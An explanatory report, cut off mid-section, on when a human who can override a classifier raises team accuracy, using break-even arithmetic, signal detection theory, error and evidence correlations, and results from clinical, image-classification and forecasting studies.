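# When a human who can override a classifier makes it more accurate

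## What does it mean for an override to make a classifier more accurate?

A classifier is a machine that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters do this with email, and hospital software does it with scans. Many organisations let a person see the classifier's answer and replace it with a different one, which is called an override. There are several reasons to allow this, including accountability. We can use elementary probability to answer much of the narrower question of whether the person also makes the final decisions more accurate.

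A classifier might label each object on a radar screen as hostile or not hostile. An operator sees the object and the label, and may overrule the label. Soldiers face a version of this task, which the military calls combat identification, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) lists it among the standard jobs for an automated aid. Team accuracy is the share of final labels, after any overrides, that are correct. This definition assumes that every object is either hostile or not, and that somebody eventually finds out which.

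### Better than what?

A team accuracy of, say, 92% means little without a baseline. The baseline could be the accuracy of the operator alone, the classifier alone, or whichever of the two is more accurate.

Most experiments compare the team with the human alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from experiments on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI working alone. On average, the teams did better than the humans alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Comparing the team with the human alone helps a buyer decide whether to give operators a classifier. It does not help anyone decide whether to keep the override, because removing the override would leave the classifier working alone.

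The two comparisons can give opposite results. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own reading, saw an AI's answer, then made a final decision. In one study, 21 medical professionals in Siena read electrocardiograms with the help of a simulated AI, which raised their accuracy from 59% to 66%. But the AI alone was right 70% of the time, so the doctors' departures from its answers lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

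When the machine is the more accurate partner, as it was in Siena, beating the machine means beating both. When the human is the more accurate, a team can beat the machine and still do worse than the human would have done unaided, in which case it may be best to switch the classifier off. So the comparison with the better of the two matters as well. Team accuracy above that mark is complementary performance. (Improvement over the human alone is a weaker achievement, and Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, call it uplift.)

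The same is true when both partners are machines. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) let a stronger language model overrule a weaker one's answers to competition mathematics questions. This raised the weaker model's accuracy at some settings, but never to the level the stronger model reached alone. Ma and Zhang conclude that an improvement on the weaker partner is not a reason to combine the two.

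Complementary performance has limits as a goal. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as a team loss (a measure of total error) lower than the loss of either the human or the classifier alone, and points out that this standard is purely relative. An operator who is right 52% of the time and a classifier that is right 54% of the time meet it by reaching 56% together, but nobody should want a team that inaccurate to monitor airspace. Nobody can check for complementary performance at the moment of decision either, because that requires the true classes, which are known only for past cases.

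### Counting the overrides

Write *a* for the machine accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right alone. Its errors make up the remaining 1 − *a*. The operator overrides some share *r* of those errors, the correct-override rate, and some share *f* of the machine's correct answers, the false-override rate. With only two classes, rejecting a wrong label means choosing the right one, so every error the operator overrides becomes a correct decision. Every correct answer the operator overrides becomes an error. Start from *a*, add what the overrides repair and subtract what they break:

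team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *a*·*f*

The overrides help if (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *a*·*f*. Dividing both sides by *f* and by 1 − *a* turns this into the break-even condition:

*r*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

This is arithmetic, so it holds regardless of how the operator decides or whether they look at the object before or after seeing the label.

For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy labels 1,000 objects and gets 950 right and 50 wrong. Two operators each catch 60% of the errors. They differ only in how often they overrule a correct label.

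| | Operator who overrides 2% of correct labels | Operator who overrides 4% of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 30 | 30 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 19 | 38 |
| Final labels correct | 961 | 942 |
| Team accuracy | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 61% | 44% |

At *a* = 95%, the right-hand side of the break-even condition is 95/5, or 19, so to break even an operator has to be nineteen times as likely to override an error as to override a correct label. The operator who overrides 2% of correct labels has a ratio of 30 and makes the classifier more accurate. The operator who overrides 4% has a ratio of 15 and makes it less accurate, despite catching just as many errors. I doubt that either operator could tell from a day's work which one they were, since they differ only by 19 spoiled labels among 950 correct ones.

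The ratio also sets a ceiling on *f*. An operator who overrides more than about 5.3% of the correct labels lowers the team's accuracy even if they catch every error. An operator who flips one label in twenty at random repairs two or three errors per 1,000 labels but spoils 47 or 48 correct ones, which lowers accuracy to 90.5%.

With two classes, an override is right exactly when the machine was wrong. So (1 − *a*)*r* is the share of objects on which the operator overrides rightly, *a*·*f* is the share on which the operator overrides wrongly, and the team gains if more than half of all overrides are right. For this classifier, that is equivalent to the operator being more than nineteen times as likely to override the machine when it is wrong as when it is right. The ratio is so high because the machine is seldom wrong, so on nearly every object an override would be a mistake.

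Both versions assume that all errors are equally bad. Accuracy counts letting a hostile aircraft through and labeling an airliner hostile as one error each. If one of these errors is worse than the other, knowing whether an operator raises or lowers accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the operator is worth having. With more than two classes, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. This leaves accuracy unchanged, so overrides raise accuracy as long as they correct more answers than they spoil.

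Ma and Zhang use this more general form. They call a repaired error a rescue and a spoiled correct answer a regression, and write the change in accuracy as rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. They also write it as the override rate multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that are rescues and the share that are regressions. The operator with the 2% rate overrides the classifier on 4.9% of objects. Of these overrides, 61% are rescues and 39% are regressions, and 4.9% of the 22-point difference is the 1.1 points in the table. Keeping the two counts separate is useful because they can change by different amounts. In one of Ma and Zhang's tests, computer programs overruled a language model whenever at least five of eight programs agreed on a different answer, which produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per hundred questions. When they required six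 programs to agree, the rescues fell slightly, to 2.59, and the regressions disappeared.

The same arithmetic applies to real decisions by doctors. In one of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, the radiologists alone 76%, and the radiologists with the AI 77%. The radiologists with the AI did worse than the AI alone because, by the published counts, they overrode it correctly 203 times and incorrectly 249 times, so only 45% of their overrides were right. They overrode 66% of the AI's errors and 20% of its correct answers, a ratio of 3.3. With an AI this accurate, the ratio would have to exceed about 4.1 for overrides to improve accuracy.

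A study of colorectal endoscopy in the same collection found the opposite. The final decisions corrected a wrong AI answer 1,199 times and replaced a right one with a wrong one 424 times. The team's accuracy was 80%, against 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues use the term Human Correction for the property that, when the final decision sides with the human against the machine, the human is right more than half the time. They prove that if the machine is more accurate than the human, and the team never departs from an answer on which the two agree, then Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementary performance.

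Suppose an operator forms their own opinion of every object and overrides the classifier whenever they disagree with its label. Then *r* is how often the operator is right when the classifier is wrong, *f* is how often the operator is wrong when the classifier is right, and the identity reduces to team accuracy being equal to the operator's own accuracy. A team can therefore be more accurate than both of its members only if the operator overrides some of the labels they disagree with and lets others stand.

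### Evidence, criteria and d′

To explain where the rates *r* and *f* come from, we need a description of how an observer, human or machine, tells hostile objects from harmless ones. The usual description is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s. Psychologists, radiologists and engineers have used it since then for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of walking on a foggy night and judging whether somebody is coming towards you. You hear a sound like footsteps and see a faint outline. The theory supposes that you combine all of this into a single number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next because the fog, people's footsteps and your own nerves vary.

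For the radar operator, the number combines speed, altitude, heading and radio silence. In the standard version of the theory, its values for hostile objects form a bell curve, and its values for harmless objects form another of the same width, centred lower. The curves overlap, so an airliner that has strayed off its route can look more threatening than an attacker flying along a civilian corridor. Even a careful operator will make some errors where the curves overlap.

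The observer turns the number into an answer by setting a criterion, answering "hostile" when the amount of evidence is above it and "not hostile" when it is below. Labelling a hostile object hostile is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Labelling a harmless object hostile is a false alarm, and labelling it not hostile is a correct rejection. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both.

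The observer cannot change the distance between the two curves by moving the criterion. That distance, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. An experimenter can calculate d′ from behaviour by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting the second from the first. In Landy's example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 without. Those rates, 78% and 35%, correspond to 0.78 and −0.39, so d′ is 1.17. The method is useful because it separates how well someone can detect a signal from how readily they say yes, so two operators may have the same d′ even if one says yes far more often.

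Getting from d′ to accuracy takes two assumptions: hostile and harmless objects are equally common, and the criterion is neutral, halfway between the two curves. The centre of the hostile curve then lies d′/2 above the criterion and the centre of the harmless curve d′/2 below it. The share of hostile objects on the correct side is the area under a standard bell curve up to d′/2, which statisticians write Φ(d′/2). By symmetry the share of harmless objects on the correct side is the same. Hence

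accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

A d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy, a d′ of 2 gives 84%, and a d′ of 3 gives 93%, so the gains shrink quickly as d′ rises. Under these assumptions, the classifier that is 95% accurate has a d′ of about 3.3.

Three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley illustrate both scales. Volunteers judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an automated aid that they were free to disagree with. The aid's sensitivity, d′_M, was 3 and its criterion was neutral, so it was right 93% of the time. In the first experiment, volunteers working without the aid had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14% (counting "orange" as the signal), which corresponds to a human sensitivity, d′_H, of about 2 and an accuracy of 84%.

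The neutral criterion is best only when the classes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. Landy shows that the ideal observer answers "hostile" when the evidence is sufficiently more probable for a hostile object than for a harmless one. How much more probable it must be depends on how rare hostile objects are and how bad each kind of error is. If one object in ten is hostile and both kinds of error are equally bad, the evidence must be at least nine times as probable for a hostile object. For an observer with a d′ of 3, this raises the criterion by about 0.7 standard deviations. The hit rate drops from 93% to 78%, but accuracy rises to almost 97%, because most objects are harmless and the observer now answers "harmless" for nearly all of those. Accuracy figures from places with different mixtures of objects are therefore not comparable, even for the same observer.

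The same reasoning applies to overriding itself. An operator deciding whether to overrule a label is trying to detect a machine error, and *r* and *f* are their hit rate and false-alarm rate. A classifier that is 95% accurate gives 19 correct labels for every error, so the ideal operator overrides only when what they see is at least 19 times as probable if the label is wrong as if it is right. The break-even condition requires the same ratio, but only on average across all overrides, whereas the ideal operator requires it for each one.

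### Confidence

An observer who works this way can base confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. With equally common classes and a neutral criterion, the odds that an answer is right are *e* raised to the power of d′ times that distance. An operator with a d′ of 2 is nearly guessing when the evidence is a tenth of a standard deviation past the criterion, with a 55% chance of being right. At one and a half standard deviations, the chance rises to 95%, which makes the operator about as reliable as the classifier.

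The operator's stated confidence can fail to reflect this in two ways. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the operator is right at that level of confidence, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Confidence discriminates if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, treats calibration and discrimination as separate standards, although it checks calibration more loosely, by comparing average confidence with average performance.

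Calibration and discrimination are separate. An operator who is right 84% of the time and reports 84% confidence about every object is perfectly calibrated, but those reports don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A colleague is also right 84% of the time, but reports 99% confidence on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one. The colleague is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could find all of the colleague's errors by looking for answers given with 90% confidence.

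The simplest index of discrimination, described in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. This index depends on how much of the scale a person uses, so it gives the overconfident colleague only nine points. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that response biases can similarly distort correlations between confidence and accuracy, and they review measures based on signal detection theory instead. One such measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and the colleague scores 1, the maximum.

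Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, computed this figure for two language models on a set of judgement tasks related to AI safety. It was 0.73 for the stated confidence of Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for that of Google's Gemini. For panels of three human raters, with their agreement used as the measure of confidence, it was 0.64. Shi and colleagues also rescaled confidence scores to fit the observed accuracy. This improved the overall calibration, but they found that better calibration does not necessarily make errors easier to identify. That is to be expected, because discrimination depends only on the order of the answers, and a rescaling that turns every 99 into an 88 and every 90 into a 60 leaves that order unchanged.

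Calibrated confidence is of little use to someone who can override a classifier unless it is also higher when they are right than when they are wrong. An operator who is 84% confident about every object has no basis for choosing which ones to overrule the classifier on. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, that operator would do best never to override it.

For *r*/*f* to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), the human's errors must differ from the machine's, since an operator who goes wrong on the same objects can't correct the machine's errors. The human must also know when to trust their own judgment, or they will change too many correct labels to wrong ones. The ratio may also exceed this threshold because the human has private information, meaning evidence about the true class that the machine does not use, such as a phone call from the control tower about a civilian flight with a broken transponder.

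## Why must the human's errors differ from the machine's?

An operator can fix a machine error only on an object they would have labelled correctly themselves. Sorting past cases by who was right shows how many such objects there are.

In Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, volunteers working alone were right about 84% of the time and the automated aid was right 93% of the time. Those figures don't determine how often both were wrong on the same image. The table gives two possibilities for 1,000 images. In the left-hand column, the errors are independent, so the volunteers are wrong on 16% of images whether or not the aid is right. In the right-hand column, the volunteers tend to be wrong on the same images as the aid.

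| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 781 | 819 |
| Only the human right | 59 | 21 |
| Only the machine right | 149 | 111 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 49 |

In both columns, the human is right on 840 images and the machine on 930. The human could correct 59 of the machine's 70 errors if the two err independently, but only 21 if their errors overlap as much as they do in the other column. With that much overlap, even a human who never changed a correct label to a wrong one could fix at most about 30% of the machine's errors.

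### The both-wrong ceiling

A perfect chooser, which researchers often call an oracle, would see both answers and pick the correct one whenever there is one. It would fail only when both answers are wrong, so no method of choosing between them can be right more often than 1 − P(both wrong), which is 98.9% in the left-hand column and 95.1% in the right-hand one.

The error correlation φ expresses this overlap as a single number. Write e_H and e_M for the human's and the machine's error rates. Record a 1 for every case the human gets wrong and a 0 for every case the human gets right, then do the same for the machine. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Its numerator is their covariance, P(both wrong) − e_H·e_M, which is the excess of shared errors over what independence would produce. Its denominator is the product of the two standard deviations, √(e_H(1 − e_H)) and √(e_M(1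 − e_M)). Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_M + φ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M))

For error rates of 16% and 7%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0112 + 0.0935φ. The left-hand column has φ = 0 and the right-hand column has φ = 0.4. Each increase of 0.1 in φ lowers the ceiling by about 0.9 percentage points. The maximum φ for this pair is 0.63, because the two cannot share more errors than the machine makes. At that maximum, the human shares every machine error and the ceiling equals the machine's accuracy of 93%.

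Shi and colleagues counted the four kinds of case for their AI safety tasks. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7%, so a perfect chooser would have reached 78.0%. It would have reached 87% if the errors had been independent, so shared errors cut the possible gain over Sonnet alone from 22 points to 13. On the held-out test items, φ was 0.41 between people and a model but 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect chooser would have gained more from pairing either model with people than from pairing the two models with each other.

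A high ceiling on combined accuracy can also be a sign that the human, the machine or both are often wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a threat-detection dataset, Hidden Agenda, on which human and AI errors hardly overlapped and the two disagreed on 60% of items. A perfect chooser would have got nearly every item right, but a real operator would have had to decide which of the two to believe on more than half of them. If exactly one of the two was wrong on each item where they disagreed, their error rates add up to at least 60%, so at least one of them was wrong on 30% of items or more.

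### Pooling the evidence

No operator is a perfect chooser, because nobody knows at the time whether the human or the machine is right. But an operator can weigh their own evidence against the machine's. How much accuracy this adds depends on the evidence correlation ρ, which compares the amounts of evidence behind the answers, while φ compares only whether the answers are right or wrong. Among objects of the same class, ρ measures how far the objects that look too threatening to the human also look too threatening to the machine.

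Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automated monitor as two noisy channels with partly correlated noise. They had in mind flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an alarm prompts the operator to look at the data. They found that the best criterion for the machine alone is not the best one for the team. The derivation below avoids that complication by assuming that the operator sees the strength of the machine's evidence, not only its label.

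We scale the human's evidence x_H and the machine's evidence x_M so that each has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and zero lies halfway between the two class averages. The human's evidence then averages d′_H/2 for hostile objects and −d′_H/2 for harmless ones, and the machine's averages d′_M/2 and −d′_M/2.

The human's evidence shares some noise with the machine's. When an object looks one standard deviation too threatening to the machine, it looks on average ρ standard deviations too threatening to the human. Subtracting ρ times the machine's evidence from the human's removes this shared noise. Within each class, the remainder, x_H − ρ·x_M, is uncorrelated with the machine's evidence.

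The remainder's average differs between hostile and harmless objects by d′_H − ρ·d′_M. Its variance is 1 + ρ² − 2ρ², or 1 − ρ². Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of what the human adds:

(d′_H − ρ·d′_M)/√(1 − ρ²)

The team now has two independent sources, the machine's evidence and the remainder. Suppose two independent sources have sensitivities d₁ and d₂, and the team adds them up with weights w₁ and w₂. The classes then differ by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ on average, and the standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio of the two is largest when each weight is proportional to its source's sensitivity, and it then equals √(d₁² + d₂²). In other words, the squares of the sensitivities add:

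team sensitivity² = d′_M² + (d′_H − ρ·d′_M)²/(1 − ρ²)

When the bell curves have equal width, no other way of combining the evidence does better. The second term contains everything the human contributes, and it is never negative because it is a square.

Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers had a sensitivity of d′_H = 2, and their aid had a sensitivity of d′_M = 3. At these values, the machine alone is right 93.3% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the best pooling rule, alongside the φ and the both-wrong ceiling that the same bell curves produce.

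| Evidence correlation ρ | Error correlation φ | Both-wrong ceiling | Team accuracy with the best pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 97.8% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.67 | 0.35 | 95.7% | 93.3% |

Raising ρ from 0 to only 0.3 removes more than half of the gain, and at ρ = 0.5 the human adds less than half a point. The table also shows that φ and ρ are not interchangeable. A φ of 0.35 looks like mild overlap, but for this pair it corresponds to an evidence correlation of two thirds, at which the human adds nothing to the team's accuracy. The human is still right and the machine wrong on about 24 of every 1,000 images, so a perfect chooser could gain more than two points. But nothing in the evidence distinguishes those images from the far more numerous ones where the human disagrees and is mistaken.

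The gain vanishes when d′_H − ρ·d′_M is zero, which happens at

ρ = d′_H/d′_M

At that point the remainder has the same average for hostile and harmless objects, so it gives no information about the class. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model in which evidence consists of separate cues. In that model, the human's weight falls to zero when the machine already has every cue the human has.

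### When the human's weight turns negative

Above ρ = d′_H/d′_M, the formula produces a gain again because the square of a negative number is positive, but this gain doesn't favor overriding. For d′_H = 2 and d′_M = 3, accuracy rises back to 95.6% at ρ = 0.9.

The best rule is to multiply the human's evidence by d′_H − ρ·d′_M and the machine's by d′_M − ρ·d′_H, add the results, and answer "hostile" if the sum is above zero. At ρ = 0.9, the weights are −0.7 for the human and 1.2 for the machine. Suppose an object produces evidence of 1.0 for the human and 0.5 for the machine, so that each alone would classify it as hostile. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the best answer is "not hostile".

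This happens because the two observers share so much noise. Harmless objects average −1 for the human and −1.5 for the machine, so a harmless object would have to look two standard deviations more threatening than usual for its kind to both of them. A hostile object would have to look typical to the human and one standard deviation less threatening than usual to the machine. When errors are this strongly correlated, an error by the machine alone is less probable than the larger error shared by both. The rule uses the human's evidence to estimate the noise in the machine's.

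A computer could apply such a rule if it had a measure of the human's evidence. The both-wrong ceiling would not limit the rule, because that ceiling applies only to methods that choose between the two answers. But a human can't apply the rule through overrides, because an override replaces the machine's answer with the human's, and this rule sometimes reverses the machine's answer because the human agrees with it too strongly. In this region, an operator who gives their own evidence any positive weight lowers the team's accuracy, so they would do best never to override the machine.

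Operators also have to know roughly how large ρ is. Kong and colleagues analyse people who weigh overlapping evidence as if it were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. With sensitivities of 2 and 3, such an operator would reach 94.5% accuracy at ρ = 0.3, almost the best possible. At ρ = 0.5 they would reach 93.2%, slightly less than the machine alone, and at two thirds 92.2%. Their overriding stops improving accuracy at about ρ = 0.48 instead of 0.67. In Kong and colleagues' model, someone who weighs the evidence correctly is never less accurate than either partner alone, so a team that does worse than the machine must be weighing it badly.

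### Is there a correlation above which no team can gain?

When the human and the machine have the same sensitivity d′, the pooling formula simplifies to

team sensitivity² = 2d′²/(1 + ρ)

This is larger than d′² for every ρ below 1. The gain shrinks as the correlation rises and disappears only when the two observers have identical evidence.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the much stronger claim that above a critical error correlation, no rule based on the two answers and their confidences can beat the better partner. For equally accurate partners, they put this limit at roughly the accuracy itself, so two partners who are each right 80% of the time could gain nothing at a correlation of about 0.8 or more. They compute their correlation, ρ, from right and wrong answers, so it is what this report calls φ. In their model, confidence directly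 reflects the evidence, so the pooling rule is among those they say cannot beat the better partner.

Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.80. They say there is probably no useful way to combine the two opinions. If the evidence is normally distributed, a φ of 0.80 at this accuracy corresponds to a correlation in the evidence (ρ) of about 0.96, and the formula gives a team accuracy of 75.2%. At a φ of 0.40, it gives 77.3%. Combining the opinions therefore helps even at 0.80, though a hospital might reasonably ignore such a small gain.

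The sketch of their proof supports the same conclusion. They set the limit at the correlation where the best possible chance of picking the right answer in a disagreement falls to the chance of being right by always siding with the more accurate partner. For equal partners, that chance is one half. By their argument, the best possible chance falls to one half only as the correlation approaches 1, so the limit for equal partners should be 1.

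Their formula for team accuracy can give impossible results. For sensitivities of 2 and 3 and uncorrelated errors, it gives about 99.5%. But both answers are wrong about 1.1% of the time, and their rule picks one of the two, so the team's accuracy cannot exceed 98.9%.

Guo and colleagues also report data from image classification. The average gain was 4.2 points among 2,153 human-machine pairs below their limit and 0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero, among 1,847 pairs above it. A gain that fades gradually would produce much the same pattern, so these data don't favour a hard limit over a smooth decline. When the partners differ in sensitivity, ordinary overriding does stop improving accuracy at some value of φ, but that value depends on the ratio d′_H/d′_M. For the 84% and 93% pair, it is about 0.35. Guo and colleagues' threshold formula, which they describe as exact only near chance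 accuracy, would give 4.3 for this pair, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### One machine, or two?

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) works out a version of the pooling result for tasks with many classes and tests it on images. In its model, the human and the machine each have a score for every possible label. The true label's score is higher on average, the scores follow bell curves, and the human's scores correlate with the machine's. The machine reports all its scores, but the person reports only a chosen label and low, medium or high confidence, so the model infers the person's scores from those.

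Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, distorted them at four levels of noise, and collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people. Five convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier, labelled the same pictures after varying amounts of training on the noise. All six human judges recognised some pictures with high confidence that at least four of the five networks got wrong. The networks also correctly labelled some pictures that nearly everyone got wrong.

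The evidence correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. The paper's expression for the strength of a human-machine pair has the same form and turning point as the pooling formula, but a_H and a_M, the average scores that the human and the machine give the true label, replace d′_H and d′_M. A higher correlation ρ lowers the pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the smaller of a_M/a_H and a_H/a_M.

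Steyvers and colleagues call a human-machine pair complementary if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This is a harder standard than beating one machine, since a well-combined pair of machines is at least as good as one. The mixed pair could meet it only if the human and the machine were similarly accurate, and this would have been true even if the correlation between them had been zero.

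The two standards can give different answers. Suppose the machine has a d′ of 3 and the human a d′ of 2, and borrow correlations of 0.4 for the mixed pair and 0.7 for two machines. The machine alone is right 93.3% of the time, the machine with the human 94.1%, and two machines together 94.8%. Keeping the override depends on whether the human improves on the single machine, and here the human does. But anyone who can afford a second, equally good machine would do better to buy it.

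Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, compared one person and one classifier with a program that combined their outputs. On ordinary small photographs, the person's error rate was 4.62%, the classifier's 6.10% and the program's 2.85%. On the noisy images from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. The program assumed that the person's and classifier's outputs were independent given the true class, which Kerrigan and colleagues judged to be nearly true of these data. The person and classifier were also close in accuracy, which is the favourable case according to the formula. The results show that the two outputs together contained enough information to reduce errors, but a person deciding when to override might not have used it as well as the program did.

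### When nobody knows how good the machine is

The pooling formula assumes that the team knows d′_M and ρ. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person can do without knowing how good the machine is. For example, a scientist can easily compare a language model's forecasts with their own, but must run the experiments to learn how often the model is right. Byun and Wilder compare their results with the human alone, so they leave open whether the pair would beat the machine.

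They first consider a person who knows exactly how the machine's forecasts relate to the truth. This person can reduce their expected squared error whenever the machine's forecast contains any information that they could not have predicted from their own forecast. This is the pooling result with the roles reversed, and the proof removes the repetition in the same way.

Now suppose the person knows only that the machine's forecasts have some minimum covariance with the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can still construct a rule that is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee exists only if

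largest possible covariance of the errors < minimum covariance of machine and truth × share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise

A precise human has little noise, so the right-hand side is small and even a slight overlap in errors removes the guarantee. If the machine's forecasts resemble the human's, the human can't tell without seeing outcomes whether the machine is tracking the truth or making the same mistakes.

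Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human forecasting errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. This correlation is closer to ρ than to φ because the errors have sizes as well as directions. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Part of the 0.963 may reflect a shared error of scale, since recalibrating the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Combining the recalibrated forecasts with the model's did not improve them further on ForecastBench and improved them slightly on the surveys.

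They also tried to make the model disagree more usefully. Telling it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the surveys, the only negative value any of their prompts produced. On the surveys, the contrarian model was less accurate than the ordinary one, with a mean squared error of 0.0351 against 0.0285, but combining it with the human forecasts gave a lower error, 0.00490 against 0.00510.

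### How far do human and machine errors overlap in practice?

Vision researchers have measured the overlap to find out whether image models see as people do. They usually use error consistency, written κ, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong, corrected for how often their accuracies alone would produce such agreement. A value of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that κ is a rescaled covariance between right and wrong answers, so it is closely related to φ. The two are equal when the observers are equally accurate, and otherwise κ is somewhat closer to zero. For accuracies of 84% and 93%, κ is about nine tenths of φ.

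*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains error consistency, κ, in terms of copying. If two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.4 is what would result if one copied the other on 40% of images and answered independently on the rest.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people classify heavily distorted photographs in a laboratory, such as pictures broken into mosaics or covered in stickers. The best models matched or beat the best people. The κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on other images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier collection of distorted images and found that people share errors with each other more than with almost any model. The overlap depended on the kind and severity of the distortion. Under severe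 blur or noise, the errors of convolutional networks were almost unrelated to people's errors.

Newer models' errors may differ less from people's. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects, which ten people had also classified. The people's errors overlapped with each other's at an average κ of 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and for 30 of those, the overlap with people's errors was lower, typically 78% of the human figure. The other four, all commercial models, matched or exceeded the human figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led this group, whose highest values were between 0.54 and 0.59. When one of these four models misread a silhouette, a person was about as likely to misread it as when another person had. This would make the models' errors harder for an operator to catch, although the finding rests on 80 images.

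Samples of that size give imprecise estimates. Klein and colleagues calculated that even 400 trials give a 95% interval about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed published comparisons, the difference between human-human and human-machine overlap held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

A low κ can also mislead when the machine is very accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. The same is true of φ, because a nearly perfect machine could share all of its few errors with the human and still have a correlation close to zero. φ is therefore informative only when reported with both accuracies.

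Most of these studies measure φ or a similar quantity, but the pooling formula uses ρ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) computes both kinds of measure for image networks and for recordings from monkeys' brains. Pairs with a high correlation of evidence also tended to have a high κ, more clearly for two networks than for a network and a monkey. This supports using κ as a rough guide to ρ, but not as a substitute.

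As a rough guide, the human in the 84% and 93% pair could add three points when κ is near 0, but nothing by ordinary overriding when κ is 0.35 or higher. Equally accurate partners would still gain at a κ of 0.4, as the radiologists did.

People in these image studies answered without seeing the machine's answer, but operators often see it. Shi and colleagues collected judgements both ways. On items that Sonnet got wrong, panels working alone were right 36.7% of the time. Panels who first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on 20.6% of the same items. On items that Sonnet got right, the panels who saw its suggestions were 7.3 points more accurate than those working alone. Overall accuracy was therefore nearly the same, at 62.5% for panels working alone and 61.7% for the others, but the panels who saw the suggestions could have corrected far fewer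 of Sonnet's errors. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the panels may have contributed.

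## How well must the human know when their own judgment can be trusted?

If the volunteers' errors in the dot experiments are independent of the aid's, then out of 1,000 images, only the volunteer is right on 59 and only the aid is right on 149. When the two disagree, the image is one of these 208. If the volunteer feels equally sure of every answer, and the aid gives the same confidence rating every time or no rating, the volunteer can't tell the 59 from the 149, so an override has a 28% chance of being right.

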